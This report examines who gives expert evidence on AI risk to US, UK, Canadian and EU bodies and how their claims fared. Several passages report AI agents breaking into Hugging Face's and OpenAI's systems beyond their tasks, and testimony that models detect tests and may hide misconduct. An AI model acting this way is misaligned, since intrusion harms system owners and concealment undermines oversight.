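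Ng's other main argument was that nobody can prove a negative. He said he could not prove that AI would not kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens here to do the same. Russell's answer to this kind of scepticism was that people were entitled to it if they already knew how to control such systems, but nobody at the forum had claimed to know. Omaar gave no number for the risk and put it in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven dangers. But Omaar conceded in writing that policymakers could not know which group of experts was right and would have to deal with the possibility.

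*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points that he thought everyone could accept, including the need for guardrails and for federal support of research on making AI do what people intend. None of the four depended on a probability. He told reporters that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected.

By September 2026, non-specialists were also discussing p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, among people who had just learned that researchers put p(doom) at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or far higher.

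### How some claims from 2023 turned out

The table compares some claims senators received in 2023 with what had happened by December 2026. The quotation from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes from Russell's statement for the December forum.

| Claim in 2023 | When it should come true | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: the chatbots of 2023 will look trivial | "Maybe a couple of years" | Right |
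| Amodei: a substantial risk that AI can supply all the missing steps for a biological weapon | 2025 or 2026 | Partly borne out |
| Casado: the AI industry has solved the "black box" problem | Already true | Wrong |
| Ng: less than a 0.1% chance that a leading AI goes rogue with a goal that would wipe out humanity | Within 100 years | Too early to judge, but one of his reasons looks weaker |

Amodei forecast what AI would be able to do, so counting attacks cannot show whether he was right. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic put tighter safeguards on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. The statement is close to what Amodei had predicted, but it came from his own company, and "could no longer rule out" is weaker than "can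 fill in all the missing pieces".

Ng had suggested watching for a public signal. He expected drug companies to become able to make many cures cheaply and quickly before terrorists could use AI to make a weapon. Those cures had not arrived when Anthropic tightened its safeguards, so either the company was taking precautions early or the signal does not work.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the other guest who warned in writing of regulatory capture. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he dismissed the objection that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions, saying recent advances had "now solved this problem". Specialists disputed this at the time. Amodei had told the Senate in July that it was hard to know what bad behaviour a system was capable of. Three years later, companies still relied heavily on reading what their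 models write while working through a task, which is not the same as understanding the models.

Ng thought an AI was very unlikely to go rogue, partly because advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and do no harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The break-in shows that a system can recognise a rule and still break it, but it does not refute his 0.1 per cent estimate because it was far less serious than trying to wipe out humanity.

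The alarmed witnesses did somewhat better here, but there are too few claims to tell which side has better judgement. A good record on one question is also weak evidence on another. Amodei had helped document the steady improvement of AI models at OpenAI in 2018 and had since watched the trend continue, so he could correct his mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting extinction. Whether a more capable model leads to a disaster also depends on criminals, police, vaccines and laws, and someone who forecasts computing power may know little about these. Likewise, Casado's mistake about black boxes hardly counts against his view that heavy regulation favours large companies.

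A safe outcome is also weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one witness puts the chance of catastrophe over ten years at 10 per cent, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. If the ten years pass safely, the first had given that result a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent. The result favours the second witness by a ratio of only 1.11 to one, which should barely change a senator's opinion of either.

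### Kokotajlo and the attack on Hugging Face

When Daniel Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September 2026, he could point to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to a forecast. He put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent, which he presented as a personal guess, and he gave no calculation for it in his five-minute statement. A single 50 per cent forecast cannot be proved wrong, because it treats both results as equally likely. A senator could still have asked what would count as automated research, and what Kokotajlo expected to see by the end of 2027 if he was right.

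His evidence from the attack was firmer. He said that about a thousand agents had taken part, knowing it was outside their assigned tasks. They had apparently had some training to behave as intended and had scored reasonably well on tests of that behaviour. One such case is enough to show that good scores do not guarantee good conduct. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave, because that also depends on how many ran without trouble, and it is not evidence for the date 2028.

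In 2023 Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems would not infiltrate other computers. Kokotajlo described a case in which AI systems had done so, and said that another group of agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The obvious way to check was to examine the logs of all these incidents, but METR had seen only part of the evidence. Kokotajlo compared its position to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refused to discuss the other dinosaur escapes.

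Kokotajlo also expected evidence to become less reliable. He said AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal little about their behaviour elsewhere. He also said that their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and that they are getting so good at hacking that they might hide traces of misconduct. If he is right, a committee that waits for clearer test results may find that later results are less informative.

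He suggested that the government redirect much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development, which would be easier to measure. He said recent estimates put that share at about half for each company, and gave 10 per cent as an example of a lower one. If the companies really slowed down, he argued, the change would be visible in the trend towards automated research.

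### Should proof of harm come before rules?

Casado wanted senators to base decisions on "factual, data-driven analysis rather than speculative fears". He complained that people who predicted the end of humanity often offered little or no data, and feared that Congress would respond with rules that stifled innovation. His Fortune commentary a year later, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), included the advice "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst" in its headline. Ng also wanted Congress to regulate uses with known risks, such as medical devices and lending, rather than the underlying technology.

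Their case is serious. If a frightening story were enough to justify a rule, Congress could ban almost anything. Mistaken rules also harm people. Ng wrote that talk of extinction was already discouraging students from entering the field and distracting officials from products that were actually risky. Both men pointed out that a large developer can absorb expensive rules more easily than a start-up or an open-source project can. Both had invested in such start-ups, which is a reason to check the argument but does not make it wrong.

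Russell would require developers to show regulators that a system was safe before releasing it. He noted that governments already require this for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He would rather prepare early and find there was time to spare than prepare too late.

Requiring proof of harm makes sense for damage that is frequent, limited and repairable. It would already justify action on some AI problems, such as bias, which Russell noted researchers had documented extensively. It works badly when the first clear case might be a catastrophe. Amodei told senators that it was hard to find everything a model could do wrong without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". Strictly requiring proof of harm would therefore mean testing models on the public.

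The demand for evidence also favours whoever holds the data, because a company that keeps its records closed can truthfully say that its critics have no evidence. Russell said he had spent three years negotiating for access to a large social media platform's data, and that the company then withdrew. An OECD official told him that about ten people had reported the same experience.

But missing data is not evidence of danger either, and a witness could defend any claim by saying "only the companies know." Witnesses who make that argument should say what the hidden records would contain if the warning were right, and what would change their minds. Ng's three steps meet that standard better than most of the p(doom) answers did.

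The two sides are closer on disclosure. Ng wanted large platforms to give agencies, academics and journalists the information they needed to spot problems. Omaar proposed an institute to develop tests for human-level AI and to warn governments if anyone built it. When Blumenthal asked in July 2023 whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, all three witnesses nodded, and Amodei said he saw no important trade-off with innovation. Such reports would give Casado the data he asks for, but they would come too late for the kind of failure Russell fears most, so he wants proof of safety before release.

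## Witnesses before the UK, Canadian and European parliaments

Experts normally need an invitation to speak to a congressional committee about AI. Select committees in the British Parliament begin with an open call for written evidence from anybody. Members then choose whom to question in public and agree a report, and the government has two months to answer it.

### How a select committee gathers evidence

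The Joint Committee on Human Rights followed this procedure for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI bill. The committee launched its inquiry in July 2025, closed the call for written evidence on 5 September and received more than 70 submissions. It held ten oral evidence sessions, the last in February 2026, and published the report that September.

A congressional chair belongs to the majority party and largely decides who is on the witness panel. A select committee chair needs members from other parties to agree to the committee's report, which is a reason to call witnesses they will take seriously. The human rights committee has six members from each House of Parliament. When it reported, six of the twelve were Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one independent, so Labour, the governing party, could not outvote the rest.

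Even with an open call, members choose the subject, the witnesses and the questions, and decide what to do with the answers. They can also appoint a specialist adviser, in this case Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham. An adviser may well affect a report more than any single witness does, but the public gets no transcript of the advice.

The UK government has a duty to respond to the recommendations that come out of witnesses' evidence, a guarantee that American witnesses often lack. The duty is loose, since ministers can reply late or reject the recommendations. Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, summarised an earlier report on AI that appeared on 2 February 2024 and was due a response within two months. Ministers published theirs on 2 May, a month late, according to UK Parliament's *Large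 language models*.

There was still little academic work on who gives evidence at Westminster when Marc Geddes, a political scientist at Edinburgh, studied the question in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*. An earlier study, Berry and Kippin's *Parliamentary select committees*, recorded every witness between 8 October and 7 November 2013 and found 583 at 167 sessions, or about three and a half per session. That total mixes experts with people called to answer for their own conduct, such as the civil servants and outsourcing executives who faced the Public Accounts Committee. Using the same data, Berry (2014) noted in *New analysis reveals what types of organisation give evidence* that trade associations appeared often.

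PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials in the UK* (2020) describes a common view among members and officials that a hearing is a "theatrical performance" rather than a neutral way of collecting facts. In this view, witnesses have to present themselves in a way that politicians can follow. A good researcher who explains things badly is therefore at a disadvantage, much as in Washington.

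Geddes later spent a year on a fellowship in Parliament, from August 2021, studying how committees use evidence. The resulting report, *Good Evidence* (Geddes, 2023), found more interest in witnesses' lived experience and in how well they represent society, but also found that the growing volume of evidence was straining committee staff. These findings are in tension, since a committee that attracts more submissions has less time to read each one. *Between diversity representation and best evidence* (Beswick and Elstub, 2019) examined a related tension between hearing a wider range of people and hearing whoever knows most.

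### Who spoke to the two AI inquiries

Ministers were late in answering the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report on the systems behind chatbots. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Members also visited Google and met small businesses at roundtables that the software firm Intuit hosted. Their specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

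The table sorts 28 of the 41 Lords witnesses, and 22 witnesses from the human rights inquiry, by main affiliation. The other 13 Lords witnesses could change the smaller numbers in the first column considerably. The 22 human rights witnesses appeared in ten panels over seven days, which matches the committee's total of ten sessions.

| Main affiliation | Lords, 2023 (28 of 41) | Human rights committee, 2025–26 |
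|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 14 | 5 |
| Industry associations | 1 | 0 |
| Universities | 4 | 5 |
| Research institutes and campaign groups | 3 | 5 |
| Legal practice and professional bodies | 0 | 3 |
| Government, regulators and public agencies | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 22 |

Even if none of the other 13 worked for a company, business would have supplied about a third of the Lords' witnesses. It supplied less than a quarter of the human rights committee's witnesses and a little under half of those in Blumenthal's Senate series. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject. The Lords committee, which covers media and the creative industries, wanted to know how the market would develop and called people from IBM, BT and an investment firm, while the human rights committee called barristers, privacy campaigners and the equality regulator.

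The labels are as crude here as in the American data. Neil Lawrence, who spoke at the first Lords session, counts as an academic, but his title is DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. John McDermid is a professor of safety-critical systems at York, but he also chaired a company, Rapita Systems, when he gave evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Counting him as a company witness would bring the company total to 15.

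The big developers sent different people to London than to Washington. Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists Google's global head of human rights, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer and a Microsoft general manager as witnesses before the human rights committee. People in such roles know their employer's policies well but may know much less about how its newest model behaves.

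The committee also seems to have viewed these witnesses differently. In January 2026 it welcomed as "expert witnesses": James Drayson, who runs the British start-up Locai Labs; Kay Firth-Butterfield, a consultant on AI governance; and Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded. In February, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, the chair referred to Microsoft and Meta as "two of the big players". The remark may have been casual, but it suits companies that have come to answer for themselves, whereas Blumenthal had called Anthropic's chief executive a "true expert".

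Judging by names, ten of the 22 witnesses were women, compared with four of the 21 in the Senate series. Several of the 22 worked in North America, including Serban; Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace; and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligent system. No union sent a witness, although the report criticizes software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

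None of the 22 witnesses appeared as someone harmed by AI either. The committee's terms of reference bar it from considering individual cases, so members mostly had to rely on lawyers, researchers and campaigners to learn about prisoners profiled by software or women whose images had been turned into sexual deepfakes. This contrasts with the interest in lived experience that Geddes found across select committees.

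Two people gave evidence to both inquiries: Rob Sherman of Meta and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society. Birtwistle had appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 alongside the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association, according to the committee's transcript. Parliamentary clerks have the same reason as congressional staff to call witnesses back.

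### What the Lords concluded about catastrophe

The peers avoided a common confusion by defining catastrophic and existential risk separately. They took their scale for catastrophic risk from the government's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, injures more than 2,000 or costs tens of billions of pounds. They defined existential risk as a global threat to human life.

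They judged catastrophic risks "not likely within three years" but said nobody could rule them out. They added that experts had no agreed warning signs for such an event, and called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. They discussed existential risk more briefly, saying that concerns about it were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities."

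The same summary also called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models and said it would be naive to rely on promises from a few companies, so these conclusions were not a general dismissal of AI safety. The peers mainly objected that government policy had swung too far towards high-stakes safety and away from commercial opportunity. They had also set out to look only three years ahead, to about the start of 2027, so a witness's fears about the systems of 2035 would have been outside the scope of their inquiry.

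The report's footnotes give some idea of whose evidence mattered. For the finding that language models would at first make existing crimes easier rather than create wholly new dangers, the report cites three oral witnesses, all from business: Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the developer Cohere; Chris Anley of the cyber security firm NCC Group; and Lyric Jain, who ran a company that tracks disinformation. Anley and Jain saw attacks and false stories in their daily work and were well placed to describe them, but that experience is little guide to what a much more capable model might do.

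For the same finding, the peers also cited written evidence from the Alan Turing Institute, the Open Data Institute and three regulators, and a government paper on security risks up to 2025. Based on this evidence, they expected near-term harms to be minor to moderate, which means at most 200 deaths on the risk register's scale.

Of the 28 witnesses in the table, Ian Hogarth, then chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had the closest professional interest in extreme risks. None of the witnesses was an academic specialist in losing control of advanced AI. If Russell or Bengio had spoken to the peers as they had to Blumenthal that July, the committee might have found it harder to call these risks "exaggerated". But it could also have heard them and disagreed, as some American senators did.

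The peers were aware that witnesses might have something to gain. They noted in their report that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or playing down risk, and asked the government to protect its new AI Safety Institute against regulatory capture. Members also had to declare their own interests, and the transcript of the October 2023 session with the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK records members' ties to witnesses.

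### How the human rights committee came to propose a ban

Two and a half years later, the human rights committee went much further. Its report contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. One recommendation is to prohibit very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

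The wording could mean that all AGI is too dangerous to build, or that Parliament should ban only systems that turn out to threaten such harm. Banning all AGI would stop the main project of several companies, while the narrower ban would require somebody to test for the danger. The committee wanted a public consultation to settle the exact list of banned practices.

The ban is also a small part of a report mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as examples of what to prohibit, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

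Among the oral witnesses, Yampolskiy is the most likely source of the recommendation. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, he told members in December 2025 that they had "a very hard job" separating existential risks from what he called mundane issues, such as privacy and biased algorithms. Serban worked at a laboratory researching safer designs for advanced AI. So this committee, unlike the Lords, had questioned at least two specialists in the kind of danger it wanted to ban.

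But some members had strong views of their own. Lord Alton, who chaired the hearings, says in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025) that he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threat from AI at a session that October, two months before Yampolskiy spoke. Alex Sobel, a member during the hearings, had become chair by the time the report came out and was separately campaigning for a law against superintelligence. The day after publication, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's ban. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

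The bill's sponsor had already argued in a PoliticsHome article that nobody would control a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods, citing warnings from Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies, most of whom had not testified to the inquiry. It is therefore hard to say whether witnesses persuaded the committee or supported what its leading members already believed. Sanders's private briefing in the US Senate raises the same difficulty.

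The committee's membership also changed. Of the eight members who attended when three lawyers gave evidence on 17 December 2025, only four were still on the committee when it reported. Baroness Lawrence, who asked Yampolskiy whether big technology companies could regulate themselves, was among those who had left. Their replacements could read the transcripts, but they had not watched him answer or been able to press him.

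The long gap before publication also meant that the oral evidence missed later events. Members took the last of it in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The report acknowledges that many high-profile developments had followed the hearings. Hawley's subcommittee in Washington heard witnesses discuss that attack by the end of September, but its members, unlike those who produced the report, did not have to agree on 233 paragraphs of text afterwards.

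### Canada and the European Parliament

In Canada, each party usually proposes witnesses, and the committee divides the places among the parties. The House of Commons industry committee began hearing evidence on Bill C-27 in the autumn of 2023. The bill combined new privacy laws with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, so privacy lawyers and officials testified alongside AI specialists. Counting all the witnesses would therefore exaggerate how much of the evidence was about AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent witnesses. Bengio testified in February 2024 and urged members to act quickly.

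The committee never reached a conclusion about catastrophic risk to compare with that testimony. Members were still working through the bill when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the bill died. Unlike the two British inquiries, these hearings concerned a bill that ministers had already written, so witnesses spent much of their time on its definitions and on how much it left to later regulations. That focus favours people who can read a statute closely.

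The European Parliament's special committee on AI worked from 2020 to 2022. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired it, and its 33 members came from across the political groups. Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted the final report, in which the committee warned that the EU was falling behind in AI. The report dealt mainly with competitiveness, jobs, security and fundamental rights. Losing control of advanced systems was a minor theme at most, as one would expect from hearings held before ChatGPT.

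This committee could not propose laws. The European Commission, which has its own expert groups, published the draft AI Act in April 2021, while the hearings were still going on. The hearings may still have influenced the Act through Tudorache, who became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on it.

### Does an open call widen the range of experts?

If open calls bring in new people, some of those who send written submissions should go on to give oral evidence. The human rights committee had more than three times as many submissions as oral witnesses. Privacy International, a campaign organisation with over 30 years' experience, was one of the groups that gave both. Its submission said it had never seen Britain deploy a technology "with this level of abandon" (Privacy International, 2025). The organisation is already familiar, and the committee would probably have thought of it without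 an open call.

At least two witnesses were chosen independently of the written evidence. David Leslie, a professor who works on the ethics of AI, and Ravi Naik, a lawyer specialising in data rights, appeared at the opening session, before the deadline for submissions. Their evidence helped members understand the problem before they had read the public's submissions.

Other groups gave only written evidence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) was not among the 22 oral witnesses, but its *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) puts ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI first in its advice to the government. Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it, and the committee later wanted its AI bill to give the convention full effect. That agreement is weak evidence of ECNL's influence, because a human rights committee had every reason to start from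 a human rights treaty.

The Lords report allows a better test, since its footnotes separate oral from written evidence. The committee numbered its written submissions up to 120, nearly three for every witness it heard. The report cites at least 21 written submitters in its introduction and its passages on how language models work, a government-owned model and near-term security risks. At least five of the 21 (the Alan Turing Institute, the government's technology department, Google DeepMind, Meta and NCC Group) also sent someone to speak to the committee in person, so at most 16 of them gave evidence only in writing.

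Some of those 16 would have been unlikely choices for a panel. The report's list of ways AI could cause harm, including loss of control, cites Martin Hosken, who wrote under his own name, alongside the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Its estimate that a national language model would cost $300–600 million to build and maintain comes from the research group Epoch. The Royal Statistical Society and the Market Research Society are also among the 16.

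The open call also helped large companies. Six of the 21 were businesses, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. A company with policy staff can easily write a submission for every inquiry, which a small charity or a busy researcher often cannot do.

The report also gives more prominence to people who spoke in person. It quotes Lawrence, Blunsom and the computer scientist Muffy Calder by name in its main text, whereas most of those who submitted written evidence appear only in footnotes. A written submission can get a fact or an argument into a report, but a minister who reads only the main text will mostly see the names of people the committee chose to hear.

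Members also cite experts who took neither route. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Lord Strasburger, who had not sat on the committee, cited a conversation with Hinton about existential risk when the Lords debated the report in November 2024. Alton quoted Hinton and Hawking during the human rights inquiry, although Hinton was not a witness and Hawking had died in 2018.

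## Who sits on official AI advisory bodies

A witness usually gets a few hours with legislators, while a member of an advisory body may work with officials for years and help write a text that later becomes law. Europe's first big dispute over who should have that role concerned the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020.

The Commission received about 500 applications and appointed 52 members, 30 men and 22 women, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that won one of the places. AlgorithmWatch had left by October 2018, and other members also joined or left, which is one reason people disagree about how many members the advisory body had.

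### Counting the High-Level Expert Group

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members, 26 of whom represented business. The Commission's final count was 50 members, 23 of them from industry. The business share was about 46% in both counts.

| Type of member | Commission's final count | EUobserver's count |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 23 (46%) | 26 (46%) |
| Academia | 17 (34%) | 21 (38%) |
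| Civil society and public bodies | 10 (20%) | 9 (16%) |
| Total | 50 | 56 |

The journalists probably counted people who had left as well as their replacements. Business made up a little under half of the members either way. Google, IBM, Airbus, BMW and Zalando had seats, as did DigitalEurope, an association to which most large technology firms belong.

The more serious difference is that a count by affiliation ignores funding. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, and a count by affiliation puts all nine outside business. Simply adding the nine to the 26 would be wrong, though, because some of those institutions are big technical universities where one company's grant may have nothing to do with the member.

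Unions and campaigners thought they had too few seats. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only when one of its own member unions withdrew to make room, and its representative complained that nobody outside the Commission knew the selection criteria. Internal documents obtained by EUobserver suggest the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. A spokesperson defended the group, citing its members' range of disciplines and views and its balance of countries and sexes. DigitalEurope's director, a former IBM executive, also called the group very diverse.

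Few members were ethicists, although the group's best-known task was to write ethics guidelines. The Commission responded that the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". The group did also advise on investment and regulation, but that does not explain why companies needed so many more seats than philosophers to write the guidelines.

### The argument over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, led the group's work on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger told EUobserver that the chair, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives threatened to leave if it stayed. The April 2019 guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

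That month, Metzinger accused the industry of "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, by which he meant encouraging long debates about ethics to distract the public and delay binding rules. The charge is hard to prove because it is about motives, and the story of the ultimatum comes mainly from Metzinger. He also granted that the guidelines were the best anyone had produced.

The companies lost some arguments. Google's representative suggested copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the European text, and other members refused. They also decided against using Google's software to write it. But a threat to walk out is effective in a group that wants a unanimous report, and a company with a product to protect has more reason to make one than a professor does. As with the diet reports that Hilgartner studied, someone who read only the finished guidelines would not have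 known of the dispute.

A year later Metzinger criticized the Commission as well. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They complained that the Commission had published its February 2020 White Paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of it from the press. The Commission had also ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, roughly one for each major European university.

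### What reached the AI Act

The group's guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of the seven in the AI law it proposed in April 2021. A footnote described environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". The final AI Act of 2024 mentions all seven, but only in its introductory recitals, where it calls them non-binding.

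Members from industry kept the language of red lines out of the guidelines, but the law now contains the kind of prohibition that Metzinger wanted. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, two months after the guidelines, the group asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals. The Act bans social scoring, along with several other practices. It is hard to say how much credit the group deserves, because campaigners and members of the European Parliament were asking for the same thing. Lethal autonomous weapons, also on Metzinger's list, are outside the Act, which does not apply to military uses.

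Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's verdict on the White Paper was also mixed. They thought its best idea was to make companies show that an AI system met the rules before selling it, and the Act requires this for high-risk systems. They thought its division of AI into high-risk and low-risk uses was far too coarse, but the Commission built the law around a version of it. The group supplied much of the law's vocabulary and some of its duties, while officials chose which ideas to turn into obligations, so neither "capture" nor "fig leaf" describes this record very well.

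Businesses still had to turn the general principles into instructions they could follow. Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, used interviews and internal documents to trace how this happened in insurance. The principles set off new negotiations among experts in the industry, where the parties had conflicting interests that ethical guidelines could not reconcile. One professional group had a recognised claim to "hybrid" expertise in both technology and ethics, so its members could present themselves as the people who could solve the problem. Doing so also improved their standing in the industry.

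Gamerdinger and Willers call this "instrumentalization from below", and it fits Gieryn's concept of boundary work. The study covers a single industry, so it does not show that the same thing happened in medicine or hiring. But it suggests that critics who look only at the first committee's membership may miss the experts who later decide what the committee's words mean in practice.

### The Scientific Panel of 2026

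The AI Act created a different sort of body, the Scientific Panel. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience (European Commission). It appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) restricted the choice by nationality. It provides for one to three members from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as suitable people apply. Nationals of those 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, or 48.

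Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss in the European Parliament, thought the national quotas were a mistake. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) argues that national governments forced the quotas on the Commission, and that a country the size of Malta or Cyprus might not have anyone ready to judge the most advanced models. Zenner wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies, including researchers in their twenties and thirties. Zenner thought earlier European groups had too many generalists.

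According to the published list of members (European Commission), all 27 EU countries have at least one member, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries have the maximum of three. The countries covered by the quota have 49 members in total, one more than the minimum, so the Commission could have appointed only one more member from elsewhere. The other 11 include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one member each from China, Ukraine and Egypt.

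A national quota does not necessarily produce a weak member. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair, is the only person from Ireland. He works at Cambridge. The quotas spread nationalities more evenly than workplaces, and eight of the 60 members have links to just two institutes. The University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the panel, and these five are Irish, Austrian, Finnish, Italian and Spanish. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, lists three more, who are the members from Egypt, Ukraine and China.

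The Commission says most members work in universities, and the rest in independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. Its member list doesn't give their employers, which are in a separate file of biographies. Computer scientists are the largest group, but the panel also includes law professors, among them Céline Castets-Renard and Michèle Finck, the philosopher Judith Simon, the economist Jakub Growiec, and Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, who study biological threats. Another member, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, used to be Slovenia's digital minister. Judging by names, about 25 of the 60 members are women, almost exactly the same share as in the High-Level Expert Group when it started.

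### How many come from AI safety organisations

At least seven members lead, or have worked for, organisations that exist mainly to study or prevent severe harm from advanced AI:

- Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix, of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception
- Hjalmar Wijk, of METR
- Adam Gleave, of the research group FAR.AI
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center
- Mantas Mazeika, of the Center for AI Safety
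- Yoshua Bengio, of LawZero

That is about one member in nine. Including people from institutes that study how to govern such risks adds at least Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Nicolas Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh, bringing the total to 11, or almost one in five. These are minimum figures, because they count only people whose careers are well known, and several of the academics also work on AI safety. Moës is the panel's vice-chair, so both of its leaders belong to this wider group.

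The High-Level Expert Group had at least one member with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on it. The increase in such members since then reflects the new panel's task as well as any change in fashion. Under the AI Act, the panel must look for "systemic" risks from the most capable models, and people who have spent years testing those models for dangerous behaviour are obvious candidates. An ethics researcher could object that discrimination and surveillance can be systemic too. The panel's specialists in law and ethics could take up those subjects, but they will compete for its time with people who study loss of control.

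### What the independence rule covers

During their two-year term, members of the Scientific Panel may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with such a company that could affect their independence. This is a large change from the High-Level Expert Group, in which companies had nearly half the seats.

An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The narrower rule does not mention past employment, so Hilton and Brundage, who both used to work at OpenAI, can serve. It does not forbid owning shares in an AI company, and it does not cover money from charitable foundations, on which many AI safety groups depend. A company can also give a grant to the university department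 where a member works, as long as the member has no contract with the company.

The call for applications (European Commission, 2025) deals with these interests through disclosure instead. Candidates had to declare anything that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives. The regulation requires members to keep their declarations up to date and the Commission to publish them. The panel's secretariat can then keep a member with a conflict off a particular task. The Commission had refused to release the equivalent papers for the High-Level Expert Group, saying they contained personal data.

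Outside testers are a difficult case. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with OpenAI, and the regulation applies the ban to "the expert" without specifying whether it also applies when the contract is with the expert's employer. Zenner was relaxed about such ties. He thought the best people in the field often have research grants, testing contracts or policy work connected with industry, and that the panel needs only to have enough members without such ties and to be impartial as a whole.

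Allowing members who used to work for AI companies seems right, because that work gives them knowledge they could not easily get otherwise. But members do not need to own shares in a company to understand its models, and those who own shares will lose money if regulators fine it. The panel would have lost little expertise by banning members from holding shares in the companies under review, though the declarations at least let outsiders see who holds them.

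### Turning advice into action

Most advisory bodies can only issue reports, but the Scientific Panel also has two formal powers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises.

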